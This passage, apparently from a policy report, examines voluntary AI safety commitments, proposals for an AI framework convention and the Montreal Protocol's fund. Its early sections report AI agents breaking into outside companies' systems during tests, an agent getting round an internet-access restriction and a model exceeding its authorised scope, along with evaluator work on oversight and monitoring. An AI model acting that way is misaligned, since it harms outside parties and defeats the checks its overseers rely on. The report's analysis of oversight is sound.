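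The AI Safety Fund is a smaller promise that companies did keep. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it with donors in October 2023, and it has funded work on biological and cyber risks. The Frontier Model Forum has since taken over running the fund from the Meridian Institute, a non-profit.

Three years on, the fund's stated size is still the original figure of more than $10 million. Its founders have no schedule for refilling it and no obligation to add more. It probably fared differently from the computing pledge because a company makes a donation once but has to give up computing power every month, when its product teams also want it.

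In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI systems. Each company's investment would be at least a hundred times the AI Safety Fund's $10 million. However, both companies described the figure as an expectation, and the money is for evaluation capacity, some of it at a business that sells services to Anthropic's customers. Any research methods it produces will be public goods only if someone publishes them.

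### The pause pledge and the pauses of 2026

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. A promise to stop work on a model is the most damaging kind for a company to keep, because the company loses time to its rivals.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and weakened this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

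There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's change. If one careful company stops while the others continue, less careful ones will take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But the new condition removes the pledge when competition is closest, which is also when a team has a reason to take risks in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. A pause that all the leading companies had agreed to, and could check, would not put the careful one at a disadvantage. Anthropic's change is therefore evidence that a company can find it hard to keep such a promise alone.

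Companies did nevertheless pause work in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used those failures to write new tests and improve its monitoring.

The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

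OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access. The company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

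No law required any of this. Giving up a planned release is a real sacrifice for a company with close competitors, and it is the closest documented example of keeping the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too risky. It is evidence against the view that companies will never make sacrifices for safety.

The pauses are weaker evidence that commitments work. Each of OpenAI's three pauses followed a failure, and the company alone decided when to stop and when to resume. The incidents were public, so customers and officials were watching. A company might well have paused in those circumstances even if it had never signed a commitment.

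### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could watch training, read internal records and ask staff what went wrong, as well as observe how the finished model behaves, which is all that an outside tester sees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) shows that OpenAI was already using outside testers, so the new part of the promise was the depth of access.

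Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

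By 15 October, Anthropic had adopted more generous terms, giving six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

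Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's business ties to Anthropic raise a different problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture is not known to hold equity in Anthropic, but Anthropic pays it directly and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

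In November 2026, METR published a result that was uncomfortable for Anthropic, estimating that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR based the estimate on interviews with staff and 11 weeks of internal data. The report came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two months after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

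Anthropic could have refused to open its data, so the report is good evidence that a company will sometimes let outsiders publish what it might prefer to keep quiet. It is a limited test of the September promise, because the work started before that promise and was separate from it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the company withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

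OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four assessors. The terms differ considerably between them.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
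| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These arrangements are useful, but they fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that Apollo can talk freely only to approved employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

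Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that an investigation is not independent if the company under examination decides so much of what the investigators see. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The blogger thezvi is more balanced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcoming the choice of assessors and regarding the projects as worthwhile. But he notes the gap that matters most for judging voluntary promises: none of the four is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

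Even evaluators with full access face a further difficulty. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in other settings. Better access to the companies will therefore help less than it should until someone funds better evaluation methods.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-part definition of accountability: others can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Embedded evaluators help with the first part and METR's right to dispute redactions helps a little with the second, but nobody in these arrangements can impose a consequence beyond bad publicity.

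### The White House accord of 2026

The promise of outside evaluation broadened on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have their boards oversee the arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

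The accord's one improvement on the 2023 commitments is that officials are asking companies about their progress. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and the White House announced dates for the main steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

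Anthropic and OpenAI already had evaluators at work when these dates were set. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November programme as part of its compliance with the accord. It probably is, but it also shows how a weaker promise can displace a stronger one. The accord calls for an outside auditor of some kind, while Altman had promised access like an employee's.

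According to the law firm and the press, the accord deals with controls and audits. It adds no shared budget for safety research, so it would do little to produce research that companies have no commercial reason to fund.

Governments can obtain firmer promises when a company needs something from them. OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, the two officials secured 20 concessions in return. The group considers the most important one to be a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Unlike summit pledges, the concessions are in formal agreements with officials who can go to court.

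### What happened in other industries

The oldest of these AI promises date only from July 2023, but voluntary programmes in other industries have run long enough for researchers to measure their results. The best-known is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and dealing with the public. In its early years the programme had no independent inspections or real penalties.

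Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used public data on toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Both groups were becoming cleaner, but the members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without penalties tends to attract companies that want a good reputation without making the effort to earn it.

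In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for the kinds of company that chose to join.

The same researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent. A likely explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. The programme apparently helped companies prevent accidents they already had reason to avoid.

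Reviews of voluntary environmental programmes find small effects or none. *Reality Check*, by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer (2007), collects studies of programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan and estimates the typical improvement at about 5 per cent. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008), pools earlier studies and finds that companies outside the programmes improved about 8 per cent more than participants. The gap was wider for programmes in which members monitored themselves.

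There are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical companies, which makes it easier to notice one that breaks a promise. The Frontier Model Forum's members also score better than other AI companies, whereas Responsible Care's members did worse than their peers. But leading AI companies compete to release new models every few months, and a delay may cost them more than a cleaner process costs a chemical plant.

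The split between accidents and pollution fits the AI record fairly well. Companies test their models and pause after a break-in, since an uncontrolled product harms their own business. They have been less reliable about giving up computing power or stopping while a rival is close, since the benefit goes largely to others. Verification research has few commercial buyers, so it belongs in this second group.

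Researchers could compare members and non-members of Responsible Care only because American law required both groups' chemical plants to report their toxic emissions. AI companies have no equivalent duty to report how much money and computing power they devote to safety research. Until they do, researchers cannot carry out a study like King and Lenox's, and it will be hard to detect when a company quietly drops a research pledge.

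## What would a framework convention on AI contain?

A framework convention on AI would set an objective and general duties, create a conference of the parties with a secretariat, require regular reports and allow protocols to be added. Scholars have proposed in some detail what one should contain, and the Council of Europe has adopted one. None of these texts sets aside money for safety research.

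### The standard parts

A framework convention would start with its objective, which limits what the rest of the treaty can do. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from a Canadian think tank, suggests an objective of "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity, which is broad enough to cover a research fund. The Council of Europe's convention has the narrower aim of keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a protocol on detecting deception inside a model would not fit easily under it.

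A framework convention would also contain general duties. The Council of Europe text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), repeatedly requires parties to "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as privacy, transparency and risk. Because of the word "maintain", a government that already has such measures need not change anything. A duty to promote AI safety research would probably work the same way, so a government that already funded a safety institute could declare itself compliant on ratifying.

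General duties usually set a minimum but no maximum. Villalobos and Maas cite the tobacco treaty, which mentions taxes among the measures parties may take to reduce demand but leaves them free to choose others. Governments can do more than such duties require, though reluctant ones can treat the minimum as all they owe.

Once the treaty is in force, the conference of the parties oversees it. The Council of Europe's conference can discuss problems, consider amendments, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes, but none of these powers lets it order a party to do anything. Drawing on the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, Villalobos and Maas argue that a conference also gives members a seat in later negotiations and makes it harder for a powerful state to pick different partners for each issue. A small country that expects the large ones to settle AI rules among themselves therefore has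 a reason to join early, even if the first duties are vague.

The secretariat prepares meetings and collects reports. The Council of Europe's convention uses the organisation's existing staff for this work. Cass-Beggs and colleagues advise against creating many other bodies in the convention itself, because states will agree faster without them. A secretariat that awarded research grants would need reviewers, accounts and rules on conflicts of interest, so negotiators in a hurry would probably leave a fund to a later protocol.

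Most treaties of this kind base their review on the parties' reports of their own conduct. A party to the Council of Europe's convention must submit its first report within two years of joining and further reports periodically. A research convention could likewise fill a gap in the evidence by requiring each government to report what the AI companies on its territory spend on safety research. Governments would need national laws to obtain the figures, but the duty would cost them little.

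Protocols come last. The preamble to the Council of Europe's convention says that "further instruments" may supplement it, but the treaty doesn't name any or set a date for negotiating them.

### Villalobos and Maas's hybrid

Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention partly because they expect governments to split without one. The United States and its allies might agree a treaty on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. China might organise a second treaty with countries that felt excluded, emphasising shared benefits and stricter rules on risk. A framework convention could cover both safety and shared benefits in general terms and leave the details to separate protocols. If governments did split, the two groups might each pay for the same safety tests and have no routine way to share the results.

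They also admit that most framework conventions have poor arrangements for carrying out and checking their duties, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires international safeguards in its own text. As a solution, they propose a hybrid with detailed duties where states already agree and vague ones elsewhere.

As evidence of agreement, Villalobos and Maas cite UN General Assembly resolutions in which states endorsed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. They think states could go on to ban some kinds of development, such as highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods. This seems optimistic. Governments can endorse these terms without agreeing on what they require, and banning systems that plan over long periods has become much more contentious since 2024. A ban might have prevented the failures that led OpenAI to suspend internal access to its model for long tasks, but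 it would also have outlawed a type of product that companies now compete to sell.

The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Most framework conventions leave the subjects of their protocols open, so a list would at least give the conference an agenda. The parties would still not have to agree on anything. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons.

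Villalobos and Maas want an international institution to verify compliance from the start. If states will not accept a full system, the convention could set up a basic one that the conference could develop without waiting for a protocol. This is probably their most useful suggestion for safety research, because even a modest inspection system would create demand for verification research.

Finally, the convention would attach economic incentives to its duties, an approach that some statistical evidence supports. Parties could open their markets only to AI developers that meet common standards, or share certain benefits of AI only with states that comply. The second idea comes from the nuclear treaty, which gives states that renounce nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. A penalty such as exclusion from a valuable market would make paying the better choice in the earlier example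 of five developers.

The hybrid has a drawback for anyone who wants a funded treaty. It makes duties specific where states agree, and states agree that safety research is good but not on who should pay for it. Negotiators who followed this principle strictly would write firm language on subjects that cost little and vague language on money. A binding duty to pay would then have to wait for a protocol, unless a group of governments made it a condition of joining.

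### A safety protocol with its own laboratory

Cass-Beggs and colleagues go further into what the protocols would say. They group nine possible ones under three aims.

| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share the benefits of AI | Access to AI tools and skills; AI for global public goods; distribution of the income from AI |
| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; manipulation and freedom of thought; military use |
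| Make decisions legitimately | Decisions about future AI that affect everyone; public debate on human-level and sentient AI |

The proposed first protocol would cover public safety, because the harm could be extreme and come within a few years, and every society has an interest in avoiding it. States that joined the protocol would not allow AI systems that pose an unacceptable global risk to be built or used under their control. They would also enforce common standards and cooperate with inspections. The strictness of the rules would depend on which of four tiers a system fell into.

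| Assessed global risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions; each country decides for itself |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards, such as outside testing and protection of model weights |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build or run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until safety methods bring the risk down |

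Five institutions would run the system. A council of governments would set the limits between tiers, and a scientific commission would estimate the risk of particular kinds of AI systems. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would rule on disputes. A joint laboratory would be the only place allowed to train AI systems above the licensing limit, and would also do safety research on behalf of all countries.

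The tiers could give developers a commercial reason, which they now lack, to pay for evaluation research. Where scientists disagree about a system's risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate. Suppose estimates of a system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe range from one in a million to one in a thousand. Regulators would act on one in a thousand, which is higher than the one in 10,000 that nuclear regulators typically allow for severe damage to a reactor core. If better tests showed that the true figure could not exceed one in 100,000, the system might move to a lower tier, where its developer could sell it. Developers would also have a reason to fund tests likely to give a reassuring answer, so someone else would need to check the tests.

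The laboratory is harder to assess. It would end the race for the most dangerous systems, since no company could build them, and its safety results would belong to everyone. But outside researchers could study such systems only on the laboratory's terms, so the objection to a single large research project applies with some force. If the laboratory's staff settled on the wrong approach to alignment, few people elsewhere could show that they were wrong.

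The laboratory's workload would also be unpredictable. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe one scenario in which AI advances slowly, safety methods work, and hardly any systems need to go there. In another, AI advances quickly without reliable methods of control, so many systems would be restricted to the laboratory, and even the laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful ones.

The proposal contains no contribution formula, fund or cost estimate, although a laboratory that trains frontier systems would be by far the most expensive of the five institutions. It mentions the Windfall Clause, an earlier idea under which AI companies would promise to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of world output. But that money would go towards spreading the gains from AI, and it would arrive only after companies had become enormously profitable, which is too late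 for the safety research.

### Treaties triggered by computing power

Assigning a system to a tier requires a judgement about risk that nobody can yet make reliably. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that starts with the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure. Developers who train a model with more than a set amount would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the audits revealed an unacceptable risk.

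The treaty would give the existing national institutes authority over developers, which their network now lacks. States could start sooner than if they had to set up a new agency and laboratory, because the institutes are already operating. Each institute would still depend on its own government for money and political support.

Proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold. Among those that Scholefield and colleagues review, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulation at 10²¹ operations and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ to identify models that need extra rules. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or to include the computation used to improve and run the model afterwards.

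Any fixed computing threshold would soon become outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the requirement halved every year, a model that needs 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ in just over two years. Miotti and Wasil want states to review the threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study the regulation of computing power, suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. National parliaments could not ratify amendments that quickly, so the treaty would need to let its conference or a technical body change the threshold without ratification.

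The audits are also limited because they depend on evaluation, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as an immature science in which small changes to a test's wording can considerably change the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti says that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be of little use to a novice trying to make a weapon.

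Righetti would design tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to show that its system is safe. Both approaches need better evidence than current tests provide. A treaty with the power to stop development would depend on safety research that still needs funding, which is a stronger reason to attach money to the treaty than general goodwill towards research.

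The European Parliament has also passed a resolution calling for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to cover technologies with global effects on security and society. The vote was 405 to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is a request, and the Parliament cannot open treaty negotiations itself.

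### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention shows what governments have so far been willing to sign. The Council's 46 member states drafted it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The talks ran from June 2022 to March 2024.

The duties mostly protect people affected by AI systems. Governments must ensure that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and should seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. They must have measures to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including testing before first use "where appropriate". They must also consider whether to ban some uses. Villalobos and Maas argue that most of these obligations repeat existing international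 rules and that the convention focuses less on risks from the most advanced models.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government chooses either to apply the convention's principles, as Norway and the European Union have done, or to take other measures consistent with its purpose, as Ukraine has. This choice looks like a compromise between governments that wanted companies covered and those that did not, since it lets both sign the same text. A research treaty that offered the same choice could leave the duties of frontier AI companies almost entirely to the countries where they are based.

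The treaty has three further exclusions, for national security, national defence and research. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is excluded entirely. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that the defence exclusion follows from the Council of Europe's founding statute, so the negotiators had little choice. No such rule appears to have required the national-security exemption. The European Union could accept it easily because the AI Act has similar exemptions for security, military uses and research.

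The third exclusion, for research and development on systems not yet available for use, is the most problematic for AI safety. It has an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which AI agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might fall under the exception if it exposed people's private data. The ordinary training of a dangerous model probably would not, even though training is when developers make many of their most important safety decisions and when outside evaluators most want to watch.

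The convention offers very little for research itself. It calls on governments to enable supervised environments for testing AI and to exchange information about risks, including those that arise in research. It has no research fund or common research programme. States outside the Council of Europe must contribute towards the conference, but even this has no fixed formula, and each state agrees its amount with the Council's Committee of Ministers.

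In late October 2026, the Council of Europe's convention on AI still needed four ratifications besides the European Union's to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The convention's status list shows that 15 member states have signed and none has ratified. None of the Union's 27 countries is on the list. The European Commission reasons that the AI Act already covers the same matters, which suggests that the Union will join on behalf of all 27. That leaves only 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members as likely sources of the three ratifications.

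Joining is also harder for countries that did not take part in the talks. They must wait until the convention is in force, and all existing parties must then agree to invite them. Villalobos and Maas point to the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which India has declined to join partly because it did not help draft it. Brazil stayed out until 2022. China has not signed the AI convention, so the treaty does not currently link the two countries with the most advanced AI industries.

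### Does a framework postpone the hard part?

Critics argue that framework conventions let governments claim success while leaving the difficult decisions for later. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls international bodies with little power to act "empty institutions". Villalobos and Maas accept that a framework convention on AI could become one. It could also do harm by giving the impression that the problem is under control and drawing attention away from better solutions.

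The record of earlier conventions gives this objection some support.

| Convention and later agreement | Years until states adopted the later agreement | Further years until it took effect | Gap between the two taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1985): Montreal Protocol | 2.5 | 1.3 | about 4 months |
| Climate (1992): Kyoto Protocol | 5.6 | 7.2 | 11 years |
| Climate (1992): Paris Agreement | 23.6 | 0.9 | 22 years |
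| Biodiversity (1992): Cartagena Protocol | 7.7 | 3.6 | 10 years |
| Biodiversity (1992): Nagoya Protocol | 18.4 | 4.0 | 21 years |

Villalobos and Maas use the gaps in the last column, which overstate the contrast between ozone and climate. The Vienna Convention took three and a half years to enter into force, and states had adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before that happened. Binding limits took just under four years from the convention's adoption for ozone and nearly thirteen for climate, which is still a large difference.

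The table also shows two kinds of delay, one in negotiation and one in ratification. States took under six years to agree on the text of the Kyoto Protocol and seven more to bring it into force. A list of compulsory protocols with deadlines would have helped only with the negotiation. Negotiators could shorten the wait for ratification by requiring only a small number of ratifications or by giving early members an advantage, such as a vote on how to spend a common fund.

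Deadlock between states, rather than the framework form, may explain why some protocols are slow. The international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück argues that states choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, which would slow any detailed agreement. Without a framework, the governments that took thirteen years to bring climate limits into force might have had no treaty at all. The ozone case shows that a framework can lead quickly to firm rules when the important governments want them.

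Even the ozone timetable would be slow for AI. The Council of Europe began its negotiations in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its convention still bound nobody more than four years later. In that time, developers released and replaced several generations of frontier models. Villalobos and Maas themselves doubt whether it is safe to begin with broad, unspecific duties, given how quickly the risks could develop.

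They reply that detailed rules can be worse if they come too early. Regulators of a new technology face the Collingridge dilemma. While the technology is young, they know too little about its effects to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to change. Multilateral treaties are also very hard to amend, so a hurried one could lock in the wrong rules for decades. For instance, a treaty that counted only the computation used in initial training would miss the gains that developers now get from further training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

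This reply is convincing for technical limits but much less so for funding. A duty to contribute to a research fund does not depend on which training methods developers use, and the fund's managers can change its topics every year as knowledge improves. If they choose badly, they waste a round of grants, whereas a badly chosen limit could bind every developer until the parties amended it. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a reason to leave technical rules to protocols or to the conference, but little reason for governments to postpone a duty to pay.

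## Why did the ozone treaties succeed, and what did their fund do?

The ozone treaties succeeded because governments set binding limits, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and paid poorer countries to comply, while companies developed substitutes for the banned chemicals. The treaties' fund helped bring in countries that would probably have refused to join without it. But it did not pay for the discovery of the main substitutes, the part of the ozone effort most like AI safety research.

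### From research cooperation to binding cuts

In the early 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. Governments began negotiating in 1981 and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the convention called for cooperation on monitoring, research and data exchange, but did not require anyone to use less of any chemical.

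The Montreal Protocol set the first limits in September 1987. Rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, which are used to fight fires. Developing countries received a grace period in which their use could still grow. These limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but members strengthened them repeatedly.

| Meeting | Main changes |
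|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Tighter schedules; controls on ten more CFCs and two other chemicals; the Multilateral Fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Tighter schedules; controls on the pesticide methyl bromide and on HCFCs; a procedure for members that break the rules |
| Montreal, 1997 | Tighter schedules; licences for imports and exports |
| Beijing, 1999 | Controls on another halon; more controls on HCFCs |
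| Kigali, 2016 | Gradual cuts in HFCs |

HCFCs were an early substitute for CFCs and do less damage to ozone. HFCs, which replaced HCFCs, do none but are powerful greenhouse gases.

Adding a chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which states must ratify. Members can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list with an "adjustment", which takes effect without ratification. An AI treaty could update its computing thresholds the same way.

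Treaty members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). That figure presumably describes production and use, since CFCs already in the air take decades to break down. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

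### Who pays into the fund

A developing country qualified for help from the Multilateral Fund if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person per year. Developed countries and the few developing countries above the limit paid into the fund, according to *International Environment*, a US government report on the fund from the late 1990s.

*Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), explains that members divide the bill by starting from the United Nations' scale for its own budget, which depends mainly on national income. Recipients pay nothing, so the donors' shares rise to make up the total. No country pays more than 22 per cent, down from 25 per cent in the first scale, which covered 1991 to 1993 (UNEP, *Annex X*). A donor can pay in cash, hand over a promissory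 note or spend part of its share directly on a project in a recipient country.

Governments agreed to contribute $240 million for the first three years and have since replenished the fund every three years. The agreed contributions for 1991 to 2026 total about $5.2 billion, or $145 million a year.

Donors paid most of what they owed in the early years. UNEP's *Annex VIII*, a 1996 note on the fund's accounts, shows that 22 per cent of contributions for 1991 to 1996 were still outstanding. More than half of the unpaid money was due in 1996, so much of it was probably late. Donors had paid about 88 per cent of their contributions for 1991 to 1995. They still owed $64.7 million for those years, and the fund expected to collect only $1.4 million of it.

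The arrears came disproportionately from countries in economic crisis. In 1992, six former Soviet and eastern European states accounted for 53 per cent of the unpaid contributions for 1991 and 42 per cent of those for 1992, according to UNEP. An AI fund with richer donors might collect more, although rich donors may also be unwilling to pay.

### How members set the total

A formula sets each donor's share, but members still have to negotiate the total. The latest round began in November 2025, when members asked TEAP in UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/6* to estimate how much recipients would need for 2027 to 2029. In May 2026, TEAP estimated that they would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion.

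Donors objected at a meeting in July. Australia and the United States said the last round had provided far more than recipients needed, and several donors wanted estimates based on countries' actual use of the chemicals rather than the maximum they were allowed. China, Indonesia and others wanted the money to match TEAP's figures. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that TEAP then lowered its range slightly, to $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

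In November 2026, members settled on $695 million, roughly half of TEAP's estimate. Only $360 million of this was new money. The other $335 million was left over, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), which adds that many delegates thought the total too low. The donors had some reason to give less, because the leftover money equalled about a third of the previous budget of $965 million. Still, $360 million is the smallest amount of new money since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation.

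New contributions total $120 million a year and each country's share is capped at 22 per cent, so no country will owe more than $26.4 million a year. That is very little for a rich government, but donors still bargained hard.

### What the fund pays for

The fund pays the "agreed incremental cost" of complying with the protocol. Incremental cost is what a country spends to comply beyond what it would have spent anyway. It is "agreed" because members have adopted a common list of eligible costs, which include converting factories, buying patents and designs, training staff, retiring equipment early and importing substitutes. The list includes research and development only as a cost of changing particular manufacturing processes.

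The owner of a hypothetical refrigerator factory that uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year wants to switch to a substitute. The percentages in the calculation below are averages that TEAP uses in its estimates, and the other figures are made up.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $1,000,000 |
| Training and trial runs | $100,000 |
| More expensive refrigerant, for two years | $200,000 |
| Savings on foam materials, for two years | −$100,000 |
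| **Incremental cost** | **$1,200,000** |
| Deduction for foreign owners, 15% | −$180,000 |
| **Grant to the factory** | **$1,020,000** |
| Fee for the agency that manages the project, 9.6% | $97,920 |
| **Total cost to the fund** | **$1,117,920** |

An owner who also doubled the factory's capacity would have to pay for the expansion, because the protocol did not require it. The deduction for foreign owners keeps the fund from subsidising multinational companies.

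If a grant of $1.02 million ends a factory's use of 100,000 kilograms of CFCs a year, it costs $10.20 per kilogram. The committee can use this measure to compare a refrigerator factory in one country with a foam factory in another, and pay for the cheaper reductions first. The fund also limits the cost per kilogram it will cover in many industries. With a limit of $8, the factory in this example would receive $800,000 and would have to find the remaining $220,000 elsewhere.

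### Who decides

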